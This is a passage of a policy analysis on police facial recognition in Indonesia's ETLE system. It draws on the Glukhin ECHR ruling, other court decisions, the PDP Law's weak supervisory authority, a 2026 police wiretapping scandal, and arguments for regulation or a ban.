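In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-sized cardboard figure of a prosecuted activist. He alleged that police used facial recognition to identify him from images on a public Telegram channel, then used live facial recognition to find and arrest him days later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. Russian law set no real limits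 on the technology, and the European court required detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse. It also held that such a minor offence could not justify such an intrusive method.

Both points apply to ETLE to some extent, because the published rules are sparse and most traffic violations are minor. But Glukhin, unlike someone who jumps a red light, was expressing a political opinion, which made his data more sensitive and raised the justification required. The comparison would be much closer if Indonesian police used the connection with Dukcapil to identify people at a peaceful demonstration. Russia also stopped taking part after its initial observations, so the judges heard less in defence of the technology than they would have from a government that contested the case to the end.

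National courts have reached different conclusions. Zalnieriute recounts that France's highest administrative court in 2022 accepted facial recognition for identifying suspects after a crime, because investigators have so much material to search, but distinguished this from live scanning of public places. Jakarta's police could cite that ruling to defend how they identified suspects after the attack on Ade Armando. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the authorities must give a defendant details of the software, including its error rate. An Indonesian driver contesting a match would need much the same information.

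### Who could hold the police to the rules

The PDP Law provides for a supervisory authority, but the draft regulation to create it was still before the president in November 2026, more than four years after parliament passed the law. In the meantime, people can complain to the communications ministry. According to Inside Indonesia, the ministry received 342 data protection complaints in 2025, of which 41 per cent involved alleged violations. That is very few for a country of Indonesia's size, perhaps because many people don't know about the law. About 75 per cent of respondents to a 2022 survey had not heard of it.

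Even once the authority exists, it may struggle to oversee the police. Under the PDP Law, the president establishes the authority, and it answers to the president, as the police chief does. The new agency would be investigating a far larger institution with more political influence. It would depend on the police to hand over records that they can describe as confidential, and the police also investigate crimes under the PDP Law. The law ties the authority's fines to annual revenue, which makes sense for a company but hardly for a police force. A president who backed the authority could get the police to comply quickly, but the protection would then depend on who was president. Fixed terms for the authority's leaders, a budget that the government cannot easily cut, and a right to inspect police systems without asking first would help.

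A wiretapping affair in November 2026 suggests what can happen without outside oversight, though it concerns phone interception and is not evidence about facial recognition. On 3 November the public learned that police had detained three generals, including Listyo Sigit Prabowo, who had been police chief until October. Investigators suspect them of illegally tapping politicians, journalists, activists and President Prabowo Subianto, according to *When Indonesia's police bugged the President* (Sulaiman, 2026). By 11 November police had named a fourth suspect. The next day Listyo's successor, Suyudi Ario Seto, accused Listyo of playing a major role, according to *Listyo ordered wiretapping, acted as 'end user'* (Hanung, 2026). The activist Usman Hamid put the number of targets at more than 6,000 in *Beyond elite conflicts* (Hamid, 2026).

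No court has tested these allegations. A lawyer for one suspect says his client only analysed numbers that others gave him and denies tapping anyone in the palace. Lowy Institute's *Eleven phones and the spectre of treason* (2026) notes that police had announced seizing 11 phones, four USB drives and an iPad, but had released no other evidence. The official version also warrants caution because, as Sulaiman points out, the case helps the president consolidate control over the police.

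The case matters here mainly because of how it came to light. Police say it began on 30 October, when an officer reported that the suspects had ordered the deletion of recordings from the official interception system. If so, discovery depended on one person's willingness to report senior officers. Supervision of ETLE also relies on reports to police chiefs, and Listyo himself signed the regulation that set it up. Such reports are little use if the chief is responsible for the misconduct, though none of this suggests that anyone has abused ETLE.

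The police's intelligence agency has since asked for regular audits and for interception records that nobody can alter or delete, according to CNN Indonesia's *Baintelkam Polri Minta Aktivitas Penyadapan Wajib Dicatat dan Diaudit* (2026). Harian Jogja's *Kasus Penyadapan Ilegal Polri ke Ponsel Prabowo, Pemerintah Siapkan Evaluasi* (2026) reports that the government has promised to review the interception rules. The same kind of record would suit face searches because it could show which officer searched for whom and why, though someone outside the police would still have to read it.

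### Regulation or a ban

*Eyes on the Watchers*, by Cronin, Saavedra Rionda and colleagues, argues that legislation cannot currently contain the risks of police facial recognition and that police should be banned from using it. It was published by the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations, whose 15 members include Indonesia's KontraS. The network also publishes minimum principles for places where police already use the technology, but says these do not amount to approval.

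Zalnieriute shares part of this worry. She criticises the judges in *Glukhin* for "procedural fetishism", because they focused on missing safeguards and avoided asking whether mass facial recognition in public places is acceptable at all. On this view, a government can require authorisation, set a retention period and continue scanning. The PDP Law lends this argument some support in Indonesia, since it forbids operators to identify people but exempts the police.

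The case against a ban is that it would also stop the uses that work. Police in Jakarta got useful leads from face matching in 2022, and a complete ban would rule out such a search even after a murder. Gikay (2026), a legal academic responding to a British government consultation, complained that campaigners and academics have a history of opposing security technologies, including CCTV, that are now widely regarded as indispensable for solving crimes. But the usefulness of face matching after a violent crime does little to justify using it whenever a number plate is hidden.

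Wahyudi's statements favour regulation. In 2019 he accepted that cameras could serve public safety and asked for limits, and he is not known to have called for or rejected a ban on police facial recognition. KontraS's membership of the network is not evidence of his own view. His conditions are demanding, though. If police had to wait for a working complaints route, a functioning authority and an Act that covers population-wide face searches, they would have to suspend face matching on ETLE today. He is not known to have drawn that conclusion publicly, and police could resume once parliament and the president had acted.
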